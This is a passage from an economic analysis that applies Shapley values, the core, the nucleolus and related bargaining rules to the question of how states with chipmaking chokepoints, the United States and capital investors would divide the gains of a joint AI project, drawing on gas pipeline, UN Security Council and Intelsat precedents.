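Routes through other countries helped Russia much less. A second pipeline through Belarus and Poland raised its share to only 60.3 percent. A simplified version of the model shows why. If the only route runs through Ukraine, Russia and Ukraine get half each. If there is also an equally good route that needs both Belarus and Poland, Ukraine's share drops to a quarter, but Belarus and Poland get a twelfth each, which leaves Russia with 7/12, or 58.3 percent. If Russia instead has an equally good direct route, which needs no other country, it gets everything.

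For the United States, moving chip orders from TSMC to Samsung would be like building the pipeline through Poland. It would weaken Taiwan, but South Korea would take part of the gain. Moving the orders to Intel would be closer to building Nord Stream, though Intel also depends on Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

### An input that the project can partly replace

Now suppose that the United States has no fallback, and that the project is worth 100 with South Korean memory and 60 without it. For simplicity, this example leaves out Taiwan and Japan and treats the United States and the Netherlands as indispensable.

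Those two can produce the first 60 without South Korea, so they get 30 each. Producing the remaining 40 takes all three, so each gets 40/3 = 13.3. South Korea therefore gets 13.3 in total and the other two get 43.3 each. If South Korea were also indispensable, all three would get 33.3. If Taiwan and Japan rejoin the project as indispensable members, South Korea gets 40/5 = 8 and the other four get 23 each.

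If the project's value fell as far as world accelerator output would in a South Korean cutoff, it would be worth only 21 without the memory, rather than 60, and South Korea's share in the three-country version would be 79/3 = 26.3. But a joint AI project wouldn't need all the world's accelerators, and governments could reserve Micron's output for it, so it would be worth more than 21 without South Korea, perhaps a lot more. As Micron's new factories open, the project's value without South Korea should rise towards 100 and South Korea's claim should fall towards zero.

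### A veto that expires

Most chokepoints would delay a determined buyer only for some years. Suppose a single buyer has a project that would earn 10 a year for ten years, but needs three years to replace the chokepoint holder's input. Without a deal, the buyer loses the first 30 and still earns the remaining 70. The two therefore split only that 30, and the holder gets half, or 15. With a permanent veto, the holder would get 50.

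This treats every year as equally valuable, which may be badly wrong for advanced AI. If a project starts three years late, a rival might already have taken its customers or gained a military lead. If the delay reduced the project's value by 60 instead of 30, the buyer's fallback would be 40 and the holder's claim would double to 30, even though the input would still take three years to replace.

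Hubert and Ikonnikova deal with delay by discounting. Suppose a new pipeline takes τ years to build and the countries discount future income at a rate r per year. A group's value is then a weighted average of what it could earn with the existing pipelines and what it could earn with its best new ones:

value = (1 − α) × (value with existing pipelines) + α × (value with new pipelines), where α = (1 + r)^−τ

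With a four-year delay and a 10 percent discount rate, α is about 0.68, so the existing network gets a weight of about a third. Ukraine's share was 31.8 percent when Russia could build no pipelines, 10.1 percent when it could build any pipeline immediately, and about 17 percent with the four-year delay.

Under the same formula, a chokepoint holder's claim would grow with the time needed to replace its input. The table assumes a project worth 100 that earns a steady income indefinitely, a discount rate of 10 percent, and no income until the replacement is ready. In the last column, the other four members are permanently indispensable.

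| Years to replace the input | Value at stake | Claim against one partner | Claim in a five-member project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 24.9 | 12.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 37.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 61.4 | 30.7 | 12.3 |
| Never | 100 | 50 | 20 |

Lowering the discount rate to 5 percent would cut the ten-year claim against one partner from 30.7 to 19.3 percent, because more patient governments give less weight to the years they would lose.

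Even the ten-year row probably overstates the Dutch claim for EUV machines, because a halt in deliveries would hurt the project only after about a year and existing machines would keep running. Leaving out the first year lowers the value at stake from 61.4 to 52.3. If the halt destroyed half of the project's income in the remaining nine years, 26.2 would be at stake, and the Dutch claim would be 13.1 with one partner, or 5.2 in the five-member project.

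In all these cases, the holder gets what the project would lose without it, divided by the number of members who must all be present to avoid that loss.

### Which divisions are stable

The Shapley value is one rule among several. Another is the core, which contains every stable division. A division is stable if no group of members could do better by leaving.

With five indispensable members, any group that leaves earns nothing, so nobody gains by leaving. A division of 96 for the United States and 1 for each of the others is stable, and so is one that gives 96 to Japan. Modica's *Class notes on Cooperative Games* concludes that the core, the set of stable divisions, has little predictive power when there are many veto players. Every country can block any deal it dislikes, so a veto alone can't determine whether a country gets 1 or 96.

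The core is far more precise, and harsher, when one veto player can choose between interchangeable partners. In the machine example, suppose C received 10, leaving 90 for A and B. A and B could drop C, build the machine themselves and divide the full 100. The same argument rules out any share for A, so the only stable division gives B everything.

The Shapley division of 66.7 for B and 16.7 each for A and C is therefore unstable. A and B together receive 83.3 but could produce 100 without C, so B might offer A 25 and keep 75. Modica suggests, in defence of fairness, that A should turn down such an offer because A would want C to do the same. This is good advice if A and C trust each other, but otherwise hard to follow.

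Modica also thinks the core can be unreasonable in large markets. Suppose that a pair of gloves is worth 1, and that a million people own a left glove while a million and one own a right glove. In the core, the owners of left gloves get everything. If two more people had left gloves, the owners of right gloves would get everything instead. Narahari reports that in the first case the Shapley value gives each owner of a left glove 0.500443 and each owner of a right glove 0.499557, which seems more sensible. But memory prices have collapsed in a similar way, so the core may be a fair guide to what SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can charge when they compete for orders. It fits South Korea less well, because the South Korean government controls exports from both SK Hynix and Samsung.

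The two approaches do not conflict if every member adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. Game theorists call such games convex or supermodular. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues note in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* that these games always have stable divisions and that the Shapley value lies at their centre. The calculations for fallback, partial replacement and delay all use convex games. In the South Korean example, the United States and the Netherlands together receive 86.7 and could earn only 60 by leaving, so they are better off staying.

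The nucleolus is a rule for choosing one division, and it always chooses a stable one if any exists. Each group's gain from staying is what its members receive minus what they could earn by leaving. The nucleolus makes the smallest of these gains as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index* (Montero 2004) explains that when a project is worth either everything or nothing, the nucleolus gives indispensable members, or veto players, equal shares and everyone else nothing. Five indispensable members get 20 each, as under the Shapley value. If the United States has a fallback of 60, both rules give it 68 and each holder 8.

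The nucleolus and the Shapley value differ on South Korean memory. The nucleolus gives South Korea 20 instead of 13.3, and gives the United States and the Netherlands 40 each. Together, the United States and the Netherlands then gain 80 − 60 = 20 from including South Korea, the same amount South Korea gains. In effect, the nucleolus splits the 40 at stake equally between South Korea and the pair, while the Shapley value splits it equally among the three countries.

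Partners who compete with each other do worse under the nucleolus. Guardiola and Meca (2025), in *The Shapley value and the strength of weak players*, study "big boss" games, in which one veto player faces several weaker ones, and losing several of the weaker ones together costs at least as much as the sum of losing each on its own. Suppose the United States earns nothing alone, 90 with Taiwan's chip factories, 60 with South Korea's, and 100 with both. The loss of Taiwan alone would cost the project 40, the loss of South Korea alone 10, and the loss of both 100. In a stable division each of the weaker players gets something between zero and the cost of losing it alone. The nucleolus gives each half of that cost:

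| | Range of stable shares | Nucleolus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 to 100 | 75 | 58.3 |
| Taiwan | 0 to 40 | 20 | 28.3 |
| South Korea | 0 to 10 | 5 | 13.3 |

The Shapley value gives the two suppliers more because it includes orders in which only one of them has arrived and the United States can't yet turn to the other. It gives South Korea more than any stable division would. Guardiola and Meca note that the Shapley value generally gives the boss less than the nucleolus does, and that the two solutions match only if the game is convex.

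### The UN Security Council

The best-known use of the Shapley value is measuring voting power. Shapley and Martin Shubik applied it to committees in 1954. A group of members is worth 1 if it can pass a motion and 0 if it can't. A member's score, called the Shapley-Shubik index, is the fraction of all the orders in which the members could join where that member's arrival turns a losing group into a winning one.

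The UN Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten temporary members. A motion needs nine votes and the consent of every permanent member. A temporary member can make the difference only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and three other temporary ones. This happens in about 0.19 percent of the possible orders of arrival. The Shapley value therefore gives the ten temporary members less than 2 percent together and the five permanent members 98.14 percent, according to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*. Each permanent member gets about 19.6 percent, close to the 20 percent it would have if nobody else sat on the council.

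Before 1965 the UN Security Council had six temporary members, and the permanent members together held 98.7 percent of the power as measured by the Shapley-Shubik index. Adding four temporary seats barely reduced their share. A joint AI project could presumably also admit many replaceable members without reducing its veto players' shares much, whereas a single new veto player would reduce them far more.

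Other indices give quite different results for the same council. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) compares three indices. A permanent member has about 100 times the power of a temporary member on the Shapley-Shubik index, 10 times on the Banzhaf index, which counts groups instead of orders, and 2.5 times on the Deegan-Packel index. The Deegan-Packel index considers only winning groups that would lose if any member left, treats them as equally likely, and divides the prize equally within each. Each such group has nine members, including all five permanent ones, so a permanent member gets a ninth, or 11.1 percent. A temporary member belongs to four in ten of these groups and gets 4.4 percent. The five permanent members together therefore hold only 56 percent of the power, although each has a veto.

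Abe points out that critics of a voting rule can choose an index that makes power look concentrated, and its supporters can choose another. A chokepoint holder could likewise choose a rule for dividing money that favors it.

The council's veto holders are more clearly indispensable than the members of a chip alliance would be. The UN Charter guarantees their vetoes, so no other country can develop a substitute for France's vote in three years, as it might for an alliance member's chipmaking technology.

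### How well the rule predicts

Real negotiations don't select joining orders at random. If the United States always joined first and the other four indispensable countries followed in random order, it would get nothing, because the first to join never completes the project, and the others would get 25 each. If it always joined last, it would get all 100. But the orders are only a way of calculating an average, and a country that joins real talks early can keep its veto to the end by refusing to commit itself until the others have signed.

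Who makes the offers probably matters more. In David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model, a member selected at random proposes a division. If enough members accept, the talks end; otherwise they select a new proposer and try again. Montero shows that a single veto player with two interchangeable partners gets everything in this model, provided it has some chance of making a proposal. It needs only one partner and can choose whichever accepts the smaller share, while neither partner can do anything without it.

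When all five members must agree, and delay reduces the value of a deal at the same rate for each, a member's average share in the model equals its chance of being the proposer. With equal chances, each member gets 20. If the United States made half the proposals and each of the others made an eighth, it would get 50 and they would get 12.5 each, even though every member still had a veto. In an American-led project, American officials would presumably draft most of the proposals.

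*Implementing with veto players* (Arin and Feltkamp, 2005) studies a bargaining game in which a veto player makes the only proposal and the others respond one by one. In one example, scaled to 100, six members can earn 100 together, and any smaller group of at least three that includes the veto player can earn 33.3. The nucleolus gives everyone 16.7, but the veto player can secure 33.3 by offering two others 33.3 each and the remaining three nothing.

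The Shapley value also ignores a country's size, except where size affects what a group can earn. With 20 each, the Netherlands would receive about 19 times as much per person as the United States. American voters might think this absurd, and their government might refuse the deal even if it was better than no deal. But the Netherlands might settle for less than 20, because a share that seems tiny to the United States could be worth a great deal to a much smaller country.

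The Shapley value also leaves out patience. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of two-party bargaining, the parties take turns making offers, and the one that loses less from waiting gets more. If one discounts the future at 5 percent a year and the other at 10 percent, and offers follow each other quickly, the more patient party gets two-thirds of the surplus. A government that believed it was in a race to build advanced AI would be impatient for a deal, which would help the chip countries, but a chip country that feared an invasion might be even less patient.

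The simple calculations also assume that a country which refuses to take part ends up no worse off than before. Suppose the Netherlands would lose 10 if the talks failed, because ASML lost sales or other governments retaliated. The five countries then have 110 to gain from agreement, counting the loss they avoid. Each gains 22, but the Netherlands starts from −10, so it ends with 12 while the others end with 22. The Shapley value can take account of such losses, but somebody has to estimate them first.

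The best defence of the Shapley value is a property that the economist Roger Myerson described in 1980. For any two members, each would lose the same amount if the other withdrew. In the memory example, the United States gets 43.3. If South Korea left, the United States and the Netherlands would divide 60 equally, so the American share would fall by 13.3 to 30. If the United States left, South Korea would lose its whole share, also 13.3. So if South Korea threatens to leave unless it gets more, the United States can threaten to leave too, and South Korea would lose just as much from that.

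The economists Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel modeled this idea as bargaining in 1996. In their model, one essential member negotiates separately with each of the others, any of them can reopen its agreement before work begins, and shares settle at the Shapley value. Hubert and Ikonnikova think this describes Russia's gas negotiations well, because Russia was essential, usually dealt with transit countries one at a time, and renegotiated often. The model would also fit a project in which Washington made separate agreements with The Hague, Taipei, Seoul and Tokyo. It would fit less well if the first agreements committed everyone to expensive factories, because later signatories could then take advantage of the money already spent.

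Montero finds other bargaining models behind the Shapley value unconvincing for majority voting. One, by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, requires every member to accept the proposal, which makes little sense in a committee where a majority can decide. But a project with five indispensable members needs everyone's consent, so the objection is much weaker there. Faruk Gul's model is harder to defend because it requires any two members to gain from merging, and two of the five indispensable members would lose by giving up one of their vetoes. So the case for the Shapley value is fairly good when inputs are complements and members have equal chances to make offers, and weak when one country can make suppliers compete against each other.

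Evidence from actual bargaining is scarce. Hubert and Ikonnikova compared their results with the transit fees and gas prices that Ukraine and Belarus had obtained by about 2001 and 2002. The Shapley value, calculated with a delay for new pipelines, came surprisingly close for both countries, while the nucleolus gave them too little. This gives some support for applying the Shapley value to the chip countries, which hold much the same kind of position as the transit countries did. But the evidence comes from a single supply chain, and measuring Ukraine's gain required guessing what it would have paid for gas if Russia had exported nothing to Western Europe.

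The prediction also depended heavily on the four-year delay and the 10 percent discount rate, which Hubert and Ikonnikova admit are somewhat speculative. Ukraine's share under the Shapley value could have been anywhere from 10 to 32 percent, depending on how soon Russia could build a route around Ukraine. Estimates for the chip countries would have the same weakness, since nobody knows whether a second maker would need eight years or twenty to produce EUV machines.

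## Does control of an input earn more than contributed capital?

A state that controls an indispensable input can usually expect more from a joint AI project than a state that contributes money, because the project can replace an investor much sooner than it can replace ASML. This advantage depends on money being plentiful. If the project needed every investor, each one could also block it by withdrawing, and would earn as much as a state that controls an indispensable input.

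### The landlord and the peasants

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik also applied the Shapley value to property in *Ownership and the Production Function* (1967), which examines a simple farm economy under several kinds of ownership, including a feudal system, a capitalist with landless peasants, a village commune and a corporation. Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) gives a short version of the case with landless peasants.

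A landlord owns a cornfield and does no work. The peasants own no land, and all work equally well. They harvest nothing without the landlord, and if he joins them, the harvest depends only on their number.

In a random joining order, the landlord is equally likely to arrive first, second, third and so on. When he arrives, he adds everything that the peasants already there can harvest, because they had no field without him. His share is therefore the average of the harvests with no peasants, one peasant, two peasants and so on, up to all of them. The peasants divide the rest equally.

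With four peasants and a full harvest of 100, the landlord's share can be anything from 20 to 80 in these examples:

| Effect of extra workers | Harvest with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 peasants | Landlord | Each peasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker is enough | 0, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 80 | 5 |
| Each worker adds less than the one before | 0, 50, 80, 95, 100 | 65 | 8.75 |
| Each worker adds the same | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 12.5 |
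| The harvest needs all four | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 20 | 20 |

Shapley compares this division with a competitive labour market, where every worker earns what the last one adds. In the second row the last worker adds 5, so the market would pay each peasant 5 instead of 8.75 and leave the landlord 80. In the third row the market wage would be 25 and the landlord would get nothing. The market rule can't be applied in the fourth row, because each peasant adds 100 and wages would total 400, which is more than there is to divide.

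The landlord does no work in any of these cases. He does well in the first two because the peasants can largely replace each other and nobody can replace his field. A government that can refuse export licences for EUV machines is in much the same position as the landlord. Investors are more like the peasants, because one investor's money can replace another's.

### The skipper who owns the yacht

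Shapley's peasants spend nothing before the harvest, but *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) describes a case in which someone has to spend money before bargaining.

A tycoon would value gourmet dining on a yacht at 240. To provide it, a chef must first spend 100 learning a particular cuisine. The skill has no other use, because no other yachts cruise nearby and only this tycoon can afford the service. The yacht also needs a skipper, but the chef and the tycoon could easily replace him. Nobody can write a contract in advance that settles who gets what, so they bargain after the chef has learned the cuisine.

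If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the consent of both the skipper and the tycoon. If the three bargain equally, each gets 80. The chef foresees that he would spend 100 to receive 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. The cruise never happens, and the three lose the 140 they could have gained together after paying for his training.

If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can replace the skipper and split the 240 evenly. The chef gets 120, which is 20 more than it costs him to learn the cuisine, so he learns it. He would also learn it if he owned the yacht.

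The skipper can claim a third only because he owns the yacht. His sailing earns him no more than an ordinary wage, since many others could do it. Hart and Moore define ownership as the right to exclude others from using an asset. They distinguish it from a right to profits, which an outsider can buy by contract without gaining control. An export licensing law gives a government a similar power to exclude people from machines it doesn't own.

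But the skipper also ends up with nothing, because his claim deters the chef. An investor in a joint AI project could face the same problem. Suppose it can build a data center for 100 that would add 240 to the project's value, but only if every veto player cooperates afterwards. The investor keeps 120 with one veto player, 80 with two, and 40 with five. With five veto players, it would build only if the data center added more than six times its cost.

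Governments could also discourage their own companies in this way. If the Dutch government charged so much for export licences that chipmakers had less to spend on ASML's machines, ASML would have less reason to develop the next generation.

Hart and Moore then ask who should own the yacht if the skipper can also invest. Suppose he can spend 100 on learning the history of the local islands, which would allow a better route and add another 240. If either the skipper or the chef owns the yacht, only the owner invests. If the tycoon owns it, both invest, because each has to bargain only with the tycoon, whose consent they needed anyway. They also conclude that assets which are useless apart should have a single owner. If one person owned the hull and another the galley, the tycoon would have to satisfy both before any investment of his own paid off. Chipmaking is similarly divided among several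 governments.

The damage comes from bargaining after the money is spent. If the chef, the skipper and the tycoon could sign a binding contract first, they could repay the chef's 100 and split the remaining 140 equally, taking 46.7 each. Investors in a joint AI project would presumably insist on a similar treaty. It would help a good deal, but it couldn't specify every licence for machines that don't exist yet, and a government could still stop a shipment on national security grounds.

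### Two veto players and three investors

Suppose a project has two veto players, perhaps the United States and the Netherlands, and three investors with equal funds. It earns a surplus of 100 if both veto players and enough of the investors take part.

If one investor is enough, an investor completes the project only when both veto players arrive before any investor. With V for a veto player and I for an investor, the five can arrive in ten patterns, and only VVIII fits, so the investors get 10 in total. If the project needs two investors, an investor completes it in three of the ten patterns (VVIII, VIVII and IVVII), and if it needs all three, in six.

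| Investors the project needs | All three investors together | Each investor | Each veto player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 10 | 3.3 | 45 |
| Any two | 30 | 10 | 35 |
| All three | 60 | 20 | 20 |

If the United States and the four chokepoint holders each had a veto, the three investors' combined share would be 1.8 percent if the project needed only one of them, 10.7 percent if it needed two, and 37.5 percent if it needed all three.

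The first two rows of the table may overstate what the investors would earn. If no single investor is essential to the project, they earn only a normal return under both the core and the nucleolus, like A and C in the machine example.

Investors of unequal size can receive very different shares. If the project costs $100 billion and three investors have $60 billion, $50 billion and $40 billion, the two smaller ones can raise only $90 billion between them, so the largest becomes a third veto player. Each of the three veto players then gets 30%, and the two smaller investors get 5% each. One can therefore test whether capital is scarce by checking whether the other investors could fund the project without the largest.

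### Whether money is scarce

Patel puts the cost of data center capacity at about $50 billion per gigawatt, so a five-gigawatt joint project would cost about $250 billion. Very few states could easily pay that alone, but the large technology companies now spend more than that in six months.

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made over $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. Amazon accounted for $220 billion of this, so the other three planned to spend at least $500 billion, twice the cost of the five-gigawatt project. No single company therefore looks indispensable, although not all of this money goes to AI, and the companies would move it to a joint project only if they expected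 to do better there than with their own data centers.

The Gulf states can contribute less capital each year than their reputation suggests. Huxiu's *中东土豪，扫货AI* (2026) cites the research firm Global SWF, which found that the world's sovereign wealth funds put about $66 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. Gulf funds supplied 43 percent of that, or about $28 billion, which would pay for a little over half a gigawatt of the five-gigawatt project. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund manages about $1 trillion and could in principle pay for the whole project, but it presumably couldn't sell a quarter of its assets quickly or at good prices.

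These investors also compete with one another. AI companies raised a record $416.6 billion in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). MGX, a state-backed investor in Abu Dhabi, closed a $49 billion AI fund and invested in the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's sovereign fund also invested when Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. An AI company that can choose between these funds doesn't have to give either of them much more than the going rate.

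Some buyers already have more money than they can use. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The cut is only about 3 percent of its budget, but it fits with ASML's warning that it can't meet all the demand for its machines. When factories are full, an extra investor mostly bids up the price of the same chips.

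There are signs that money could become scarcer. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, has turned negative at both Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, according to JRJ's *AI基建竞赛持续升温* (2026). The four companies have also promised almost $2.4 trillion in future spending, though this includes leases of up to 30 years and some things unrelated to AI. The credit rating agency S&P forecasts that six companies, including these four, will spend over $1.3 trillion in 2027 and that their free cash flow won't recover until 2029, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). Until then they will have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) notes that even Abu Dhabi turned to outside investors on a large scale for the first time to fill MGX's fund.

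Bostrom (2025) observes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that few private investors can supply hundreds of billions of dollars, but that this had not yet been a decisive limit for the leading AI companies. It still doesn't seem decisive for a project costing a few hundred billion, especially because the governments behind it could tax and borrow. If the project cost several trillion dollars, it might need nearly every large investor, and the Gulf funds would then control a chokepoint too.

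MGX's profits are harder to reconcile with the idea that capital earns only a normal return. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX gained $20 billion on its stake when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. The United States, by contrast, would have collected about $9 million from its 15 percent charge on Nvidia's H20 sales. So far, one state has earned far more by investing in AI than another has by charging for permission to sell chips.

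Part of MGX's gain was a reward for risk, since it could have lost its money, and investors who backed less successful companies made no such profits. But its early investment probably earned more than was needed to compensate for the risk. Few investors will supply billions of dollars to a young company, so money can be scarce at the start and plentiful a year later. A state that wants to earn a large share of a joint AI project by investing in it should therefore offer its money before other investors are convinced.

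### Normal returns, sunk costs and dilution

An investor gets the 3.3 on top of a normal return, so the total return is better than that figure suggests. Suppose the project costs 200 and pays out 320 a year later. If a normal return is 10 percent, investors first recover 220, leaving a surplus of 100. Three investors who share the cost equally put in 66.7 each and get back 73.3 before any of the surplus. If any one of them would have been enough, each gets another 3.3 and earns 15 percent in total. If the project needed two, each earns 25 percent, and if it needed all three, 40 percent. The chokepoint holder gets 45, 35 or 20 in these three cases without putting up any capital.

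The investor also loses most of its bargaining power once it pays. It can refuse to contribute to the next round, but it can't take back a finished data center. A chokepoint holder can keep bargaining as long as the project needs new machines, spare parts or upgrades. This advantage is limited, because chips can't be taken back after delivery either. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that American dependence on ASML and TSMC could end once the United States owned enough chips to build human-level general AI.

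Foreign investors also worry that the host government might seize the project or tax away its profits. Bostrom thinks governments would be strongly tempted to do so if AI companies became enormously rich or central to national security. He suggests placing data centers in several countries and writing investor protections into treaties. The Dutch hold over chipmaking is less exposed to this risk because ASML's main factory is in the Netherlands.

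New investors can dilute old ones. If a state owns a tenth of a project's shares and the project doubles its shares by selling new ones to others, the state then owns only a twentieth. It loses no money if the new investors pay a fair price, because it now owns a smaller part of something larger, but it loses half its voting power. By contrast, a chokepoint holder loses very little power when replaceable members join, as in the UN Security Council example.

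However, leverage fades as other countries build substitutes, while shares in the project keep their value even if another country learns to make EUV machines. A country that expects its leverage to weaken therefore has good reason to exchange it for shares while it can. Using leverage also hurts the country that holds it. The Netherlands pays nothing to keep its licensing law on the books, but when it uses the law, ASML loses sales and the government loses goodwill.

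### Shares in proportion to investment

The members could avoid arguing about leverage by dividing the gains according to how much money each put in. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, did roughly this. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964.

Intelsat's permanent treaty of 1971 (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) set each member's investment share equal to its share of all use of the satellites, subject to a small minimum. The accompanying operating agreement (CyLaw) required members to supply capital in proportion to these shares and entitled them to repayment of that capital and compensation for its use. A member responsible for 10 percent of the traffic therefore supplied 10 percent of the capital and owned 10 percent of the network. It also paid the same rates to use the satellites as everyone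 else.

The treaty tied votes only partly to investment. A member with a large enough investment share got its own seat on the board of governors, and smaller members could combine their shares to get one. Five or more small members from one region could also share a seat regardless of how little they had invested, though the treaty limited the number of these seats. Each country had one vote in the assembly, which considered general policy.

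Dividing shares by investment has some advantages. Accountants can measure an investment, whereas nobody knows what the project would lose without Dutch machines. Selling shares also raises money that the project needs, which a veto does not. Above all, states have no reason to look for ways to block the project. Under the Shapley value, a sixth country that found a way to block a project with five veto players would get 16.7 percent, even if it contributed nothing new. Under Intelsat's rules, it would get only the share it had paid for.

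Bostrom's open global investment model goes further than Intelsat because private investors could take part too. One or more companies would develop advanced AI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world, including America's rivals, could buy shares. He suggests limiting any one country to perhaps 20 percent. He prefers ordinary company law to a new international organisation because investors already understand it and a treaty could take years to negotiate. Governments would still regulate the companies but wouldn't have to fund the whole project.

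All shares in Bostrom's example give a right to profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. If a company had a million class A shares and a thousand class C shares, the owners of the class C shares would hold half of the 2 million votes with 0.1 percent of the shares. So even in an investment model, the founders have to decide who may buy control and at what price.

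Intelsat's founders had to bargain over their formula too. Telephone traffic could be measured objectively, but bargaining power helped determine which traffic counted. The interim agreement of 1964 based votes on international traffic, but it also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Forethought points out that this helped the United States, with its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent as new members joined. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5 percent of the votes, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. By the time the permanent agreement took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40 percent of the votes. The founders had all expected the American lead in technology to shrink and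 the Europeans to bargain from a stronger position later.

### Why a chokepoint holder might refuse

Intelsat's other members had little choice. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. The United States needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and ground stations, but it didn't need their satellites. For AI, it relies on Dutch lithography and Taiwanese chips, and Forethought concludes that its allies would have more bargaining power in an AI project than in Intelsat.

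Suppose the Netherlands buys 2 percent of the shares in a joint AI project and gets nothing for its export licences. If the shares are open to everyone, it could buy them whether or not it granted the licences. In the earlier ten-year estimate, the project would lose 26.2 out of 100 if ASML's deliveries stopped. The Netherlands would bear 2 percent of that loss, or about 0.5, and the other members would bear the rest, more than 25. The Netherlands would therefore gain by refusing the licences if a rival project offered it more than 0.5 for priority, or if another government threatened more than 0.5 of damage to Dutch trade.

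The Netherlands might not even get 2 percent of the surplus for its money. In the earlier example, the project costs 200 and pays out 320 a year later. If many buyers expect that payout and compete for the shares, they will bid up to about 291 for all of them, leaving themselves a normal return of 10 percent. Whoever sells the shares then keeps the whole surplus. A state gets any of the surplus by investing only if it can buy below that price, as early investors sometimes can. In an investment model, the right to buy at cost is often valuable, and the founders would have to decide which states received it.

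Forethought and Bostrom both give a reason why a chokepoint holder might accept a small share anyway. If advanced AI produced vast wealth, even 2 percent of it could be worth more to the Netherlands than anything else its government might do. Bostrom also recognizes that this argument is weaker because many states care about their position relative to others. A Dutch minister might well ask why the country should accept 2 percent when the project would struggle without the Netherlands and the Americans were getting 60 percent.

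The founders could also count both kinds of contribution. Shapley has a second farm model, in which many people each own some land and do some work. A member's share of the harvest is approximately

A × (its share of the land) + (1 − A) × (its share of the labour)

where A is the average harvest, as the number of workers rises from zero to full strength, divided by the full harvest. If each worker adds the same amount, A is one half. If a few workers are almost enough, A is close to 1, and ownership of land counts for nearly everything.

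If we treat control of chokepoints as land and money as labour, with A as the weight given to control, a state with a fifth of the control and 2 percent of the capital would get 11 percent of the project when A is 0.5 and 16.4 percent when A is 0.8. The comparison is loose, because half a field still grows corn, while half of the chokepoints produce no chips. But the formula gives negotiators a single number, A, to argue about, and A should fall as money becomes scarcer.

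Bostrom mentions a simpler exchange in a footnote. The United States could offer the right to buy class C shares, which carry a thousand votes each, to countries that helped it restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands could qualify through its export controls, but it would still have to pay for its shares.

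## Would the chip countries gain by bargaining as a bloc?

The chip countries may well do worse by bargaining as a bloc. If all four are indispensable, the Shapley value gives them a combined 80 out of 100 when each bargains for itself, but only 50 when they merge into one party. This runs against the common advice that countries dependent on American technology should unite before they negotiate. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) urges Europe, Japan and South Korea to combine their strengths to keep some choice and bargaining power. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expect that developing AI together would strengthen such countries in talks on how to govern it.

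### Merging complements and merging substitutes

The chip countries' combined share drops from 80 to 50 because the total is split equally among the parties that can stop the project. When the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States bargain separately, each gets 20. If the four chip countries bargain as a bloc, the bloc and the United States get 50 each, which leaves 12.5 for each member of the bloc. The American share rises by 30 although the United States contributes nothing new.

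Smaller blocs do badly too. The table uses the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. Like the Shapley value, it averages over joining orders, but it counts only the orders in which the members of a bloc join consecutively.

| Chokepoint holders in the bloc | Each member | Each holder outside | United States | All four holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 20 | 80 |
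| Two | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Three | 11.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Four | 12.5 | – | 50 | 50 |

The bloc would be hard to hold together, because a country gains by staying out when others merge. A member that left the four-country bloc would raise its share from 12.5 to 33.3 percent. A second could then go from 11.1 to 25 percent, and after that either of the remaining two could go from 12.5 to 20 percent. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga model this choice in *Bargaining and membership*. Each member announces whether it will stay or leave, and everyone then receives their Owen value. They prove that if members switch one at a time, whenever switching pays, they always reach a point where nobody wants to switch. With four indispensable holders, that point is reached when each negotiates separately.

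Interchangeable suppliers, by contrast, gain by merging. In the machine example, A and C make identical halves and get 33.3 between them, because B needs only one of them. If they merge, B has no alternative supplier, and they get 50.

Most real inputs lie in between. Suppose the project is worth nothing if the United States works alone, 100 if it has two suppliers, and x if it has only one of them. If the suppliers bargain separately, they get a total of (200 − x)/3. If they merge, they get 50, so merging helps them only if x is more than 50. If the suppliers differ, merging helps when the project's values with each one alone add up to more than 100. In the earlier example, the project was worth 90 with Taiwan's factories and 60 with South Korea's, a total of 150, so a merger would raise the two countries' combined share from 41.7 to 50.

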